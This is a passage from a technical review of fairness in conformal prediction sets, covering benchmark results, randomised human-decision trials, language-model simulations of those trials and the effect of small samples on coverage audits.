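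The Nursery data contain applications to nursery schools, which the classifier sorts by priority. An average set size of 0.80 means that at least a fifth of the sets were empty, and an empty set is no advantage to an applicant even though it is smaller. Empty sets occur when a classifier is more accurate than the target requires, because the threshold then excludes even the most probable label for some applicants.

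García-Galindo and colleagues also give results for a diabetes dataset, but those for the 80% target are unreliable. The averages for logistic regression and the random forest are identical to the last digit in every row, so one set of figures was probably copied from the other. For all the datasets, they report the average set size over everyone but not the gap in set size between groups, so a candidate model with a small coverage gap could still give one group much larger sets.

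*Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* also uses the Nursery data, but the researchers created the disparity themselves by adding random noise to the priority labels of families with poor finances and certain parental occupations. The noise made those applications harder to classify. Their method then raised coverage for these families to 90%. The experiment is a reasonable test of whether a method can find and protect a badly covered group, but it doesn't measure how unequal coverage would be for real nursery applicants.

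### From gaps to harm

Benchmarks of this kind are good at showing which method changes which gap, at least for a given classifier and score. They are less informative about which groups are worse off, because the size of a gap does not identify the groups on either side of it. In Gao and colleagues' FACET results, the gap in set size doubled under group-conditional calibration. The largest sets went to people of unknown age, while older people's sets became smaller and missed the true occupation more often.

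Whether that change harmed older people depends on how users act on the sets. A user who already recognises a farmer in a photograph loses nothing when the set omits "farmer", unless the omission persuades them to change a correct answer. A user who has no idea may do better with two labels than with four, even if the shorter list is wrong slightly more often. The same difference in set size could therefore make one group's decisions worse or have no effect, so researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without the sets, separately for each group.

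## Randomised trials with human decision makers

Prediction sets can make people more accurate, but not equally for every kind of case. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave 450 paid participants one of three tasks: naming everyday objects in awkward photographs, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a proper name in a sentence refers to. They randomly assigned participants to work with no help, with the classifier's three most probable labels, or with a conformal prediction set. They matched the coverage of the conformal sets to that of the three-label lists, so the two kinds of help differed only in list length and in whether that length varied with the classifier's uncertainty.

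On all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with three-label lists. For the Reddit comments, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. But when the photographs showed objects that the classifier often got wrong, such as bandages, batteries and buckets, people with prediction sets tended to do worse than people with no help.

These groups were of objects rather than people, but a classifier that reads older patients' scans poorly might mislead doctors in the same way. Cresswell and colleagues therefore ran a second series of trials to measure how much prediction sets help with different demographic groups.

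### Design of the fairness trials

The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which limits the temptation to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. They hypothesised that prediction sets can improve people's decisions more for some groups than for others, and that group-conditional calibration makes this inequality larger than pooled calibration does.

The researchers recruited 600 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants, and assigned 200 to each of three tasks: naming the occupation in FACET photographs, the occupation in Bias in Bios texts, or the emotion in RAVDESS recordings. In every task, the groups consist of the people in the data, not the participants.

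Within each task, 50 people worked in each of four arms:

- no prediction set (the control arm)
- average-k sets
- conformal sets with pooled calibration
- conformal sets with group-conditional calibration

Each participant saw a labelled example of every class, practised on 20 cases and then answered 50 scored ones, giving 30,000 scored answers across all participants. The screen listed all possible labels. Outside the control arm, it also showed the prediction set and its stated coverage. It did not show the classifier's probabilities. Participants had to choose one label but could ignore the set, and they learned the correct answer after each choice. They had no time limit, although the FACET photographs disappeared after one second to make the task harder. Each correct answer earned a bonus of one penny.

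For each task, the researchers drew ten random samples of 50 test cases and gave each participant one sample. People in different arms therefore judged many of the same cases, which reduces the risk that one arm did better because its photographs were easier.

### Average-k sets

Average-k prediction keeps every label whose probability is above a single cut-off. The developer chooses an average set size, k, instead of a coverage rate. With m possible labels, the classifier produces m probabilities for each calibration case. The developer pools the probabilities from all cases and sets the cut-off so that a fraction k/m of them exceed it.

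For example, 10,000 biographies and ten occupations give 100,000 probabilities. The cut-off for an average of 1.5 labels per set keeps the highest 15,000. This step does not use the true labels. To match the conformal sets, Cresswell and colleagues chose the k that gave about 90% coverage on separate labelled data.

If the classifier's probabilities are correct, average-k sets include the true label at least as often as any other sets with the same average size. They lack conformal prediction's formal coverage guarantee, but like conformal sets, they are larger when the classifier is less certain. Including them in the trials helps to show whether unequal benefits are specific to conformal methods.

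### From answers to odds ratios

Fifty answers from one skilled participant are not fifty independent pieces of evidence about a calibration method. To account for this, the researchers used generalized estimating equations, a form of regression that allows for correlation between answers from the same person. The model has the form:

log odds of a correct answer = (effect of the arm for this group) + β × difficulty

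The size of a case's pooled prediction set measures its difficulty, whichever arm the participant was in. The model estimates a separate effect for every combination of arm and group, which allows for the possibility that prediction sets help with photographs of younger people but not with those of older people.

The odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability. For a type of prediction set t and a group a, the odds ratio compares the odds with and without sets:

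OR(t, a) = odds with sets of type t, for group a / odds without sets, for group a

An odds ratio above 1 means that the sets helped. The trials' measure of inequality is maxROR, which compares the groups with the largest and smallest odds ratios:

maxROR(t) = max over groups a, b of OR(t, a) / OR(t, b) − 1

Here is a calculation with invented accuracies and two age groups, leaving out the adjustment for difficulty.

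| | Younger people's photographs | Older people's photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without sets | 60% | 50% |
| Odds without sets | 0.60/0.40 = 1.50 | 0.50/0.50 = 1.00 |
| Accuracy with sets | 68% | 52% |
| Odds with sets | 0.68/0.32 = 2.13 | 0.52/0.48 = 1.08 |
| Odds ratio | 1.42 | 1.08 |

The maxROR is 1.42/1.08 − 1, or about 31%. Accuracy improved by 8 percentage points for one group and 2 for another, so the maxROR does not mean that accuracy improved 31% more for one group.

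Equal odds ratios can also correspond to different improvements in accuracy. An odds ratio of 1.5 could mean a rise from 50% to 60%, or from 90% to only 93%. And maxROR doesn't depend on which group gained more. If sets mainly helped with a group that people found hard, they would narrow an existing gap in accuracy, yet this would count as inequality under maxROR, just as widening the gap would.

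### Results by group

The table gives the odds ratios from the trials. An asterisk marks those that differ from 1 at the 5% significance level.

| Task | Group | Pooled | By group | Average-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | Younger | 1.34 | 1.37* | 1.19 |
| | Middle | 1.20* | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| | Older | 1.08 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| | Unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| | **maxROR** | 26% | 51% | 11% |
| Bias in Bios | Women | 1.46* | 1.91* | 1.91* |
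| | Men | 1.63* | 1.44* | 1.42* |
| | **maxROR** | 12% | 33% | 34% |
| RAVDESS | Women | 1.34* | 1.43* | 1.32* |
| | Men | 1.36* | 1.12 | 1.30* |
| | **maxROR** | 1% | 28% | 2% |

Group-conditional sets had a higher maxROR than pooled sets on every task, as the researchers had predicted. The FACET figure of 51% is the Younger group's odds ratio of 1.37 divided by the 0.91 of the Older and Unknown groups. An odds ratio of 0.91 would lower accuracy from 70% to 68%, so by this estimate people judged photographs of older people slightly less accurately with the sets than without them. CLIP was also most accurate on the Younger group. The change in accuracy differed between the most and least improved age groups by 1.8 percentage points with average-k sets, 3.2 with pooled sets and 6.3 with group-conditional sets.

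On RAVDESS, pooled sets helped almost equally with women's and men's recordings, even though coverage differed by 3.9 points between the two groups. Using separate thresholds for women and men nearly removed that gap, but the odds ratio rose for women and fell for men.

Pooled sets helped more with men's biographies, while group-conditional sets helped more with women's. Without adjusting for difficulty, the difference in accuracy gains between the genders was about 3 to 3.7 percentage points with all three types of set. By that measure, there is little evidence from the biographies that separate thresholds increased the overall inequality.

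### Why equal coverage might make decisions less equal

Cresswell and colleagues attribute their results to the trade-off between coverage and set size. Group-conditional calibration tends to lengthen the harder group's sets and shorten the easier group's. If people benefit more from short sets than from a few extra points of coverage, the easier group gains and the harder one loses.

Longer sets have two opposite effects on a decision. They include the true label more often, but they also leave the person with more labels to choose from. For people who always choose from the set:

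accuracy = coverage × (share of correct choices when the set contains the true label)

Suppose that pooled calibration covers the harder group 80% of the time with sets of about two labels, and that people pick the true label 75% of the time when the set contains it. Their accuracy is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. Separate thresholds raise coverage to 90% but lengthen the sets to about four labels. If people now pick correctly 65% of the time when the true label is in the set, accuracy falls to 58.5%, but if they do so 70% of the time, it rises to 63%. The explanation therefore depends on how much harder it is to choose correctly from a longer set, which is likely to vary with the task and the person's expertise.

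The earlier accuracy trial provides some evidence on this point. On the Reddit comments, Cresswell and colleagues tested a less well-tuned version of the RAPS score, which increased the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 labels at the same target coverage. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People were about equally accurate with both versions when the sets were the same size, but the less well-tuned version produced fewer singletons (sets with one label), for which accuracy was highest. The 2.2-point drop is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.8, and the comparison was not part of the registered plan.

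Another reason longer sets go with lower accuracy is that the classifier tends to be uncertain about cases that people also find hard. Participants in the control arm, who saw no sets, made more mistakes on these cases too. Comparing the arms on the same cases controls for this difficulty, and in that comparison the conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label. Singleton frequency, the share of a group's sets with exactly one label, may therefore affect how much the group benefits.

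In the fairness trials, Cresswell and colleagues identified the groups whose accuracy improved most and least for each combination of task and type of set. They then plotted the gap in improvement against the two groups' differences in coverage, average set size, singleton frequency and adoption, which is how often participants chose a label from the set. The gap was larger where set sizes and singleton frequencies differed more, but it had no clear relationship with differences in coverage or adoption. They therefore recommend aiming for equal set size or equal singleton frequency across groups instead of equal coverage.

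The plot has only nine points, one for each combination of task and set type, and the three points from each task are not independent because they share a control arm. An effect of coverage would also have been harder to detect, because coverage differed by at most about 5 percentage points between the plotted groups, while singleton frequency differed by up to about 60. The result does not rule out an effect on people if sets left out one group's true labels far more often.

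### Does set size account for the results?

Set size explains the difference between pooled and group-conditional calibration better than it explains the average-k results. The next table lists the set-size gap (in labels) alongside maxROR.

| Task | Pooled | By group | Average-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | 0.75, 26% | 3.16, 51% | 1.10, 11% |
| Bias in Bios | 0.03, 12% | 0.43, 33% | 0.01, 34% |
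| RAVDESS | 0.07, 1% | 0.71, 28% | 0.12, 2% |

Moving from pooled to group-conditional calibration increased both the size gap and maxROR on all three tasks. On RAVDESS, maxROR also rose with the size gap across all three types of set. But on the biography task, the average-k sets had almost identical average sizes for women and men and produced the highest maxROR. Their odds ratios were nearly the same as those of the group-conditional sets, whose size gap was 0.43 labels. Unless the average-k result was due to chance, equal average set sizes were not enough to equalise the benefit here.

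Singleton frequency might explain this exception, since it can differ between groups with the same average set size. Testing this would require comparing the singleton frequencies for women and men in the average-k arm with those in the pooled arm, where the benefit was more equal. Which occupations the sets contained could also matter, since someone reading about a surgeon can rule out "dentist" more easily than "physician".

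FACET has an exception in the other direction, where average-k sets had a larger size gap than pooled sets but less than half the maxROR. Cresswell and colleagues cite FACET with average-k sets as a case where similar set sizes went with fair outcomes. But their plot compares only the age groups that improved most and least, which can have similar set sizes even if another group's sets are much larger. Average-k sets also had about half the coverage gap of pooled sets, which could have contributed to the fairer result.

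No arm of the trials was designed to equalise set sizes. The average-k and pooled sets had similar sizes across gender on two tasks only because of how the classifier's probabilities happened to be distributed. *On the Burden* summarises the human experiments as showing that Equalized Set Size can improve fairness, but a direct test would need an arm with thresholds chosen to equalise sizes. Such thresholds could lower the harder group's coverage well below the levels in these trials. Average sizes also depend on the makeup of each group, as *Tilted Mondrian* points out, so equal averages do not guarantee equally useful sets for people in the same occupation.

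The large FACET effect may partly reflect the RAPS settings, which made prediction sets for a hard group likely to jump suddenly to four labels. The trials compared particular prediction sets, and other ways of equalising coverage could affect decisions differently. A method that increased set size less might have done less damage.

### How much could be due to chance

Several of the odds ratios are not statistically significant, including every average-k result on FACET and both values of 0.91. The paper presents maxROR as a descriptive statistic, with no confidence interval or significance test. Because maxROR always divides the larger odds ratio by the smaller, random variation tends to push it above zero even when the sets help all groups equally.

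A rough calculation indicates how far. Each arm of the Bias in Bios trial collected 2,500 answers, about half for each gender. If 70% of answers are correct and all answers are independent, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the two genders' odds ratios is:

√( 4 / (1,250 × 0.7 × 0.3) ) ≈ 0.12

The 4 in this formula comes from the four accuracies, for women and men with and without sets. With no real inequality, a trial of this size would then produce a maxROR of about 10% on average, and one trial in twenty would exceed 27%. The 12% for pooled sets is therefore consistent with sets that help equally. The 33% and 34% for the other two types of set are somewhat higher than chance would usually produce, and the 28% on RAVDESS, which has the same number of answers, is close to the 27% threshold.

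The reversal on the biographies is harder to attribute to chance. Dividing women's odds ratio by men's gives 0.90 with pooled sets and 1.33 with group-conditional sets, a change of about three standard errors. The calibration method probably affected which gender benefited more. Whether it made the benefit more unequal is much less certain, because that requires women's advantage with group-conditional sets to be larger than men's advantage with pooled sets.

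The evidence is weakest for older people. The Older group has only 91 FACET test images, so each arm collected only about 160 answers about them. Under the same assumptions, a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.91 would run from about 0.57 to 1.46, so the sets could have considerably harmed or helped judgements of older people. All participants also worked from the same ten samples, so these answers concern only about 30 different photographs, and a few unusual images could have influenced the result.

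Cresswell and colleagues acknowledge that some results missed significance because there were too few observations. They argue that unequal group sizes are normal in real data and an important part of the fairness problem, and that consistent results across three independent datasets make up for the uncertainty about individual groups. This consistency supports the second hypothesis but doesn't settle it, because if the two calibration methods were equally fair, group-conditional sets would still come out worse on all three tasks one time in eight. The researchers have published their data, so others can calculate proper confidence intervals for maxROR.

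### From online workers to professionals

The participants were members of the public. Of the 599 who shared their details, 324 were in their twenties and ten were 60 or older. They needed fluent English and a computer but no experience of recruiting or judging emotions. Radiologists or experienced recruiters could be better at rejecting implausible labels, which would make long sets easier to use. They might also notice more often when the true label is missing from a set.

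Participants' skill relative to the classifier also matters. In the accuracy trial, the classifier's most probable label was right for 67.2% of the Reddit comments, while people given conformal sets were right for only 59.1%. Such people would do better to follow a reliable single label than their own judgement. An expert who is more accurate than the classifier would gain less from a singleton and could lose more by trusting a wrong one.

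Unlike most people at work, participants also found out immediately after every answer whether they and the prediction set had been right, so they could learn how far to trust the sets. A recruiter may never learn that a rejected applicant was suitable. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* describes a more general difficulty, that it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to a decision maker's goals and strategies. Knowing that a set contains the true label 90% of the time does not show a person how to choose from it, or when to choose a label outside it.

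Later research has mostly focused on comparing pooled and group-conditional calibration. *Beyond Procedure*, by Liu and colleagues, restates the human results but omits the average-k arm, which was the clearest exception to the set-size explanation. Among earlier fairness studies of conformal prediction, it names only one other that examined decisions as well as sets, Tasar's work on deferral, which used randomly assigned labels in place of human decisions. Cost is one obstacle to repeating the experiment with more groups and methods. Participant payments for the fairness trials came to about £1,500, and a trial with doctors or recruiters would cost far more per answer.

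## Simulated trials with language models in place of people

To avoid the cost of human trials, Liu and colleagues had language models make the decisions. This let them compare five calibration methods on four tasks. They conclude that label-clustered calibration is the best compromise between fairness and usefulness, and they advise developers not to calibrate by demographic group. The conclusion and the advice both depend on whether the models respond to prediction sets as people do.

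### How a simulated trial works

1. The model receives instructions, one test case, the list of all possible labels and a prediction set from one calibration method. In the control condition it gets no set.
2. It chooses one label from the full list. Because its answers vary at random, it answers the same question between four and eight times, each time without seeing its earlier answers.
3. The share of correct answers becomes the accuracy for that case and method.
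4. A regression compares accuracy with and without sets for each group.

The regression is the same type as in the human trials, with one extra term:

log odds of a correct answer = (effect of the method for this group) + β × difficulty + γ × adoption

Difficulty is again the size of the case's pooled prediction set. Adoption is the share of the model's answers that fall inside the set it was shown, and is set to zero in the control condition. The regression allows for correlation between answers about the same case rather than between answers from the same participant. It gives an odds ratio for each group, and maxROR compares the odds ratios of the groups that benefit most and least.

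| Task | Model | Answers per case and method | Total answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 8 | 67,200 | 31 hours on one graphics card |
| Bias in Bios | GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 60,000 | $0.82 |
| RAVDESS | GPT-4o-audio-preview | 5 | 10,800 | $16 |
| ACSIncome | Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 240,000 | 23 hours on one graphics card |

The simulated trials cost far less than the human fairness trials, which cost about £1,500. Liu and colleagues also consider it an advantage that models don't tire or learn during the experiment. But learning is part of how people use prediction sets. The human participants got feedback after each choice, while the models saw each case in isolation.

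The printed prompts also differ from the described design. Liu and colleagues say that the model is given the coverage guarantee with each set, but only the RAVDESS prompt includes it. The other three describe the set as a shorter list of labels that are "more likely to be correct", which could also describe a list with 60% coverage. On ACSIncome, the prompt with a prediction set includes the person's race, but the control prompt does not. If the experiment used these prompts, its odds ratios mix the effect of the set with the effect of including the person's race, which also defines the groups.

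### The check against human results

Three of the tasks have human results for pooled and group-conditional calibration. The table compares the simulated maxROR values with those Cresswell and colleagues measured in people.

| Task | People, pooled | People, by group | Models, pooled | Models, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | 26% | 51% | 9.0% | 38% |
| Bias in Bios | 12% | 33% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
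| RAVDESS | 1% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

Group-conditional calibration was less fair than pooled calibration on all three tasks, for both people and models. On RAVDESS, though, inequality under group-conditional calibration was almost three times as high for models as for people. On the biographies, the difference between the two methods was large for people but very small for models.

Liu and colleagues present the simulation as a cheap way to diagnose trends and rank methods, for which the order of the methods matters more than the size of the effects. Even so, matching people's order on all three tasks is weak validation, because a stand-in that ordered the two methods at random would do so one time in eight. Including the average-k sets from the human trials would have made the test harder. Their benefit was unequal on the biographies even though average set sizes were almost equal, so a model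 that reacted only to set size would probably have failed to reproduce it.

The match on the biographies may be luck. Liu and colleagues recalculated maxROR on 1,000 random resamples of the models' answers and report averages of 9.0% for pooled and 9.7% for group-conditional calibration, each with a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. They cite the small standard errors as evidence of stability, but these almost certainly describe the average over the 1,000 resamples, which becomes more precise as resamples are added. Multiplying by √1,000 gives the spread of a single estimate, about 7 points, which is much larger than the 1.2-point difference between the two methods. The same calculation gives spreads for the two methods of 12 and 19 points on FACET and 35 and 38 on RAVDESS. The methods differ by 29 points on FACET and 69 on RAVDESS, which is more than the spreads but not overwhelmingly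 so.

People gained more on women's biographies with group-conditional sets and more on men's with the other type of set, but GPT-4o-mini gained more on women's with both types.

### Adjusting for adoption

Liu and colleagues added adoption to the regression because, without it, maxROR on Bias in Bios was 27.4% for pooled calibration and 9.9% for group-conditional calibration, the reverse of the human ordering. They attribute the reversal to the model's unusually high adoption rate, 98.2%, for men's biographies with pooled sets. Choosing a covariate because it restores the human ordering means that ordering can't also serve as an independent test of the simulation.

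Controlling for adoption is also questionable, because the prediction set affects it. A longer set contains more of the model's answers even if the set has no influence on those answers. And if a set helps by leading the model to the right label, comparing methods at equal adoption removes part of the benefit the trial is meant to measure.

Liu and colleagues recognise that the adjustment could distort the comparison, so they checked by letting the effect of adoption differ between groups. The added terms were not significant on FACET or Bias in Bios, and maxROR hardly changed (from 37.7% to 37.4% for group-conditional calibration on FACET, for example). On ACSIncome, some of the regression's estimates were unstable, but maxROR again stayed almost the same. They left out RAVDESS because the larger model did not fit stably on its 360 test recordings.

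The calculation nearly guarantees that maxROR will be stable, so its stability is less reassuring than it looks. The regression has a separate term for every combination of method and group, so its average predicted accuracy for each combination closely matches the observed accuracy, whatever other covariates it contains. The match would be exact if the regression treated all answers as independent. Liu and colleagues then average the predictions over the same cases, so adding adoption as a covariate changes the predictions for individual cases but has little effect on the averages that determine maxROR.

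The published accuracies confirm this. Odds ratios calculated directly from them, with no regression, give the following values of maxROR:

| Task | Pooled, direct | Pooled, reported | By group, direct | By group, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | 7.4% | 9.0% | 35.1% | 37.7% |
| Bias in Bios | 7.2% | 6.9% | 8.6% | 8.1% |
| RAVDESS | 8.3% | 10.5% | 69.5% | 79.2% |

So the adjustment did not create the match with people, and it can't explain the earlier reversal either. With pooled sets, the regression without adoption gave odds ratios of 1.03 for women and 1.31 for men. In the main results, accuracy rose by 2.2 points for women and 1.3 for men, which corresponds to odds ratios of 1.16 and 1.08. These odds ratios are too different to come from the same answers, so the reversed result probably came from another run of the experiment. If so, the methods ranked in opposite orders in two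 runs on the same task.

### Five methods on four tasks

The five methods are pooled, group-conditional, label-clustered, group-clustered and backward calibration. In *Backward Conformal Prediction*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) first fix the maximum number of labels in a set, then find the smallest error rate at which the set stays within that limit. The method compares each label's score with the average calibration score instead of using ranks, and it guarantees coverage of at least one minus the average of the resulting error rates.

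For this method, Liu and colleagues used a different nonconformity score, the negative logarithm of a label's probability. The table gives maxROR, then the percentage-point change in overall accuracy compared with no set.

| Calibration | FACET | Bias in Bios | RAVDESS | ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 9.0%, +2.9 | 6.9%, +1.8 | 10.5%, +23.2 | 19.4%, +5.7 |
| By group | 37.7%, +3.0 | 8.1%, +2.0 | 79.2%, +23.5 | 17.5%, +0.2 |
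| Label-clustered | 13.5%, +4.8 | 1.6%, +0.8 | 12.1%, +25.1 | 7.2%, +4.0 |
| Group-clustered | 14.5%, +3.2 | 12.5%, +2.1 | 110.3%, +21.8 | 23.1%, +4.3 |
| Backward | 8.5%, +1.5 | 0.3%, +0.5 | 17.0%, +18.1 | 19.7%, +0.3 |

In Liu and colleagues' table, label clustering had the lowest average maxROR over the four tasks, 8.6% compared with 11.4% for both pooled and backward calibration. But it was the fairest method only on ACSIncome, and pooled calibration had a lower maxROR on FACET and RAVDESS. The table therefore does not fully support the statement in their abstract that label-clustered methods "consistently deliver superior substantive fairness".

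Backward calibration's maxROR values are low partly because its sets helped little. Sets that change no decisions would have a maxROR of zero. Backward calibration produced no single-label sets on any task, and it improved accuracy on the biographies by only half a point.

On FACET, maxROR understates the benefit of label clustering. The model was least accurate on photographs of older people, at 65.3% without sets. Label-clustered sets raised this to 72.9%, giving older people the largest odds ratio of any age group. These sets also narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst age groups from 18.0 to 14.5 points, whereas group-conditional sets widened it to 21.7. Yet the extra help for older people raises maxROR, which indicates more inequality. However, the improvement was measured on 91 photographs, and the two methods differed in their score settings as well as their calibration.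 Label clustering used a RAPS penalty of 1.38, which makes sets of more than four labels much less likely than the 0.16 used for group-conditional calibration.

ACSIncome shows the opposite problem, where maxROR is similar for very different results. Pooled sets raised accuracy by 4.0 to 6.8 points for every racial group, with a maxROR of 19.4%. Group-conditional sets had a maxROR of 17.5%, but they hardly raised overall accuracy and slightly lowered it for Black people and for people of two or more races. The group-conditional sets in this experiment were also suspiciously long, so their lack of benefit is weak evidence about the method in general.

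### Coverage gap or set-size gap?

Liu and colleagues plotted maxROR against the coverage gap and the set-size gap, fitting a separate regression line for each of the four tasks. All the lines slope downwards for the coverage gap, so methods with more equal coverage tended to have less equal benefits. They all slope upwards for the set-size gap, and Liu and colleagues conclude that set size is the better guide to fair decisions.

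Each line has only five points, one per calibration method. The published figures give these correlations with maxROR:

| Task | Coverage gap | Set-size gap |
|---|---|---|
| FACET | −0.95 | 0.93 |
| Bias in Bios | −0.69 | 0.80 |
| RAVDESS | −0.73 | 0.97 |
| ACSIncome | −0.68 | 0.03 |

With five independent points, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Only three of the eight correlations are that strong, and the points are not independent, because all five methods share the same test cases and control answers. On ACSIncome there is practically no relationship with the set-size gap, even though the line slopes upwards.

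The strong correlations mostly reflect a difference between two kinds of method. On RAVDESS, the two methods that use a person's group had set-size gaps of 0.58 and 0.59 labels, while the three that ignore group had gaps of 0.04 or less. The fitted line in effect joins these two clusters of points, so it can't separate the effect of unequal set sizes from that of anything else the group-based methods share. The pattern doesn't hold among the three methods that ignore group, since backward calibration had a smaller set-size gap than pooled calibration on RAVDESS but a higher maxROR.

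The experiment that varied the number of label clusters on the biographies is a cleaner test because it leaves out the group-based methods. The set-size gap was smallest with two clusters, but maxROR was lowest with six, at 0.5%. With seven clusters, the size gap was slightly larger than under pooled calibration, but maxROR was 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for pooled calibration. Across all ten settings, the correlation between the size gap and maxROR was 0.09. This suggests that small differences in the size gap are a poor basis for choosing a method. It does not show that set size is irrelevant, because all the size gaps were small and the maxROR values are noisy.

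### How much depends on the model

Each task used one main model as a stand-in for people. Repeating a question eight times reduces the random variation in that model's answers but does not show how another model or a person would respond.

Liu and colleagues tried a second model on the biographies, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, and the results show how much this can matter.

| Calibration | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
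|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 6.9% | 50.0% |
| By group | 8.1% | 66.3% |
| Label-clustered | 1.6% | 36.0% |
| Group-clustered | 12.5% | 59.3% |
| Backward | 0.3% | 36.2% |

The broad pattern is the same, with label clustering and backward calibration at the low end and the two group-based methods at the high end. But changing the model raised every value by more than 30 percentage points, more than any change of method did with either model. The human values of 12% and 33% lie between those of the two models. Without sets, Llama-3.2-3B was right 67.5% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 79.0%. Pooled sets raised accuracy by 8.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.8 points for GPT-4o-mini.

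GPT-4o-audio-preview, which stood in for people on RAVDESS, named the right emotion for 21.1% of recordings without a set, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight emotions. With pooled sets it reached 44.3%. Picking at random from those sets, without listening to the recordings, would have been right at least 52% of the time, given the sets' coverage, average size and share of single-label sets. Almost all of the model's success came from the sets, and it used them poorly. Its answers from outside the set were never correct, and 42% of them were not among the eight permitted emotions. This model also produced the largest inequalities in the whole comparison, 79% and 110%.

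A more capable model may not behave more like a person. Models generally chose labels from the set more often than people did, and in early experiments Liu and colleagues found that more capable models relied on the set more. People who distrust a set, or who have information the classifier lacks, may respond to a long list differently than models do. Liu and colleagues propose varying the adoption rate in future work, which would show how far the ranking of methods depends on it.

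### Should developers avoid calibrating by group?

Liu and colleagues advise developers to "avoid demographic conditioning", meaning methods that give each demographic group, or cluster of groups, its own threshold. They argue that these methods tend to make set sizes less equal and recommend clustering labels instead.

The RAVDESS results support this best. Replacing pooled sets with group-conditional sets raised the model's accuracy on women's recordings from 44.8% to 50.6% and lowered it on men's from 43.8% to 38.6%. On FACET, the same change lowered the model's accuracy on older people's photographs from 69.5% to 65.4%.

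On the biographies, following the advice would have made accuracy more equal between genders by lowering it for both. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 83.0% for women and 79.1% for men with group-conditional sets, but 81.0% and 78.5% with label-clustered sets. These differences are small and may be due to chance. Still, a recruiter would have little reason to prefer label-clustered sets merely because their maxROR was lower.

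The advice also doesn't distinguish between using a person's group to equalise coverage, as group-conditional calibration does, and using it to equalise set size. Gao and colleagues, in *On the Burden*, calculated thresholds to equalise set size across the FACET age groups. None of the five methods in the simulated trials did this, so the trials provide evidence against separate thresholds aimed at equal coverage, but not against every use of demographic information. Ignoring group membership is also closer to a procedural standard than to substantive fairness, which Cresswell and colleagues describe as seeking equitable outcomes even if that means treating groups differently.

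Label clustering also gives up the coverage guarantee for each demographic group. If a recruiting system forwards applications to the departments in each prediction set, nobody corrects omissions, and unequal coverage harms applicants directly. The simulated trials cannot show which method is better for such a system because they only measure decisions by someone who sees the whole case and can choose a label outside the set.

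Four of the researchers who gave the advice have since returned to group-conditional calibration. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao and colleagues keep that method's coverage guarantee for each group and adjust the scores to reduce inequalities within occupations and other subdivisions.

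## How small samples distort an audit

An audit estimates each group's coverage from a limited number of cases, so it can find a gap between groups that the prediction sets cover equally well, or miss a real gap. Both errors are most likely for small groups. In the FACET experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, the Older group had 299 calibration images and 91 test images.

### Calibration error and test error

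A threshold computed from few calibration cases may be too high or too low (calibration error), and the test cases may happen to be unusually easy or hard (test error).

Calibration error follows a known distribution. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, its true coverage varies from one calibration set to another as follows:

coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) gives a short proof for independent cases with continuous scores. The proof replaces each calibration score with the share of the population's scores at or below it. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and keep the order of the scores. The threshold's share is its coverage, so coverage behaves like the k-th smallest of n independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which has this Beta distribution regardless of the classifier.

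The mean of the distribution is k/(n + 1), the usual guarantee. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, object that when n is small, this mean is a poor guide to the coverage of any single calibration set. If the Older group has its own threshold, k = 270 and its coverage follows a Beta(270, 30) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. Group-conditional calibration would require that many cases in each group, and only FACET's Middle group has enough.

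With true coverage p and m test cases, test error has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m), or 3.1 percentage points for 91 images at 90% coverage. Measured coverage combines test error with calibration error and follows a beta-binomial distribution, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains. The combined variance is very nearly the sum of the two variances, so the standard deviation for the Older group is about 3.6 points.

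| Age group | Calibration images | Test images | Calibration error (SD, points) | Test error (SD, points) | Combined (SD, points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 711 | 276 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Middle | 2,144 | 729 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Older | 299 | 91 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Unknown | 846 | 304 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The calibration column applies only when each group has its own threshold. An error in a pooled threshold raises or lowers coverage for all groups together, so it adds little to the gap between them. With separate thresholds, splitting the Older group's 390 images equally between calibration and testing would have reduced its combined error from 3.6 to 3.0 points.

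### The largest of several gaps

Like maxROR, the coverage gap is biased upward because it compares the two most extreme groups. Even if all groups have the same true coverage, their measured values scatter around it.

If every age group has a true coverage of exactly 90%, the expected gap in measured coverage is about 4.2 points at FACET's test sizes. This figure includes test error only, so it applies to pooled calibration. Separate thresholds add calibration error, which raises the expected gap to about 4.9 points.

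The 2.6-point gap that Cresswell and colleagues measured under group-conditional calibration is therefore smaller than chance alone would produce on average. The gap is compatible with equal coverage but does not prove it. If the Older group's true coverage were only 84%, about one audit in fourteen would still measure it at 90% or more, and a standard one-sided test at the 5% level would miss the shortfall about half the time.

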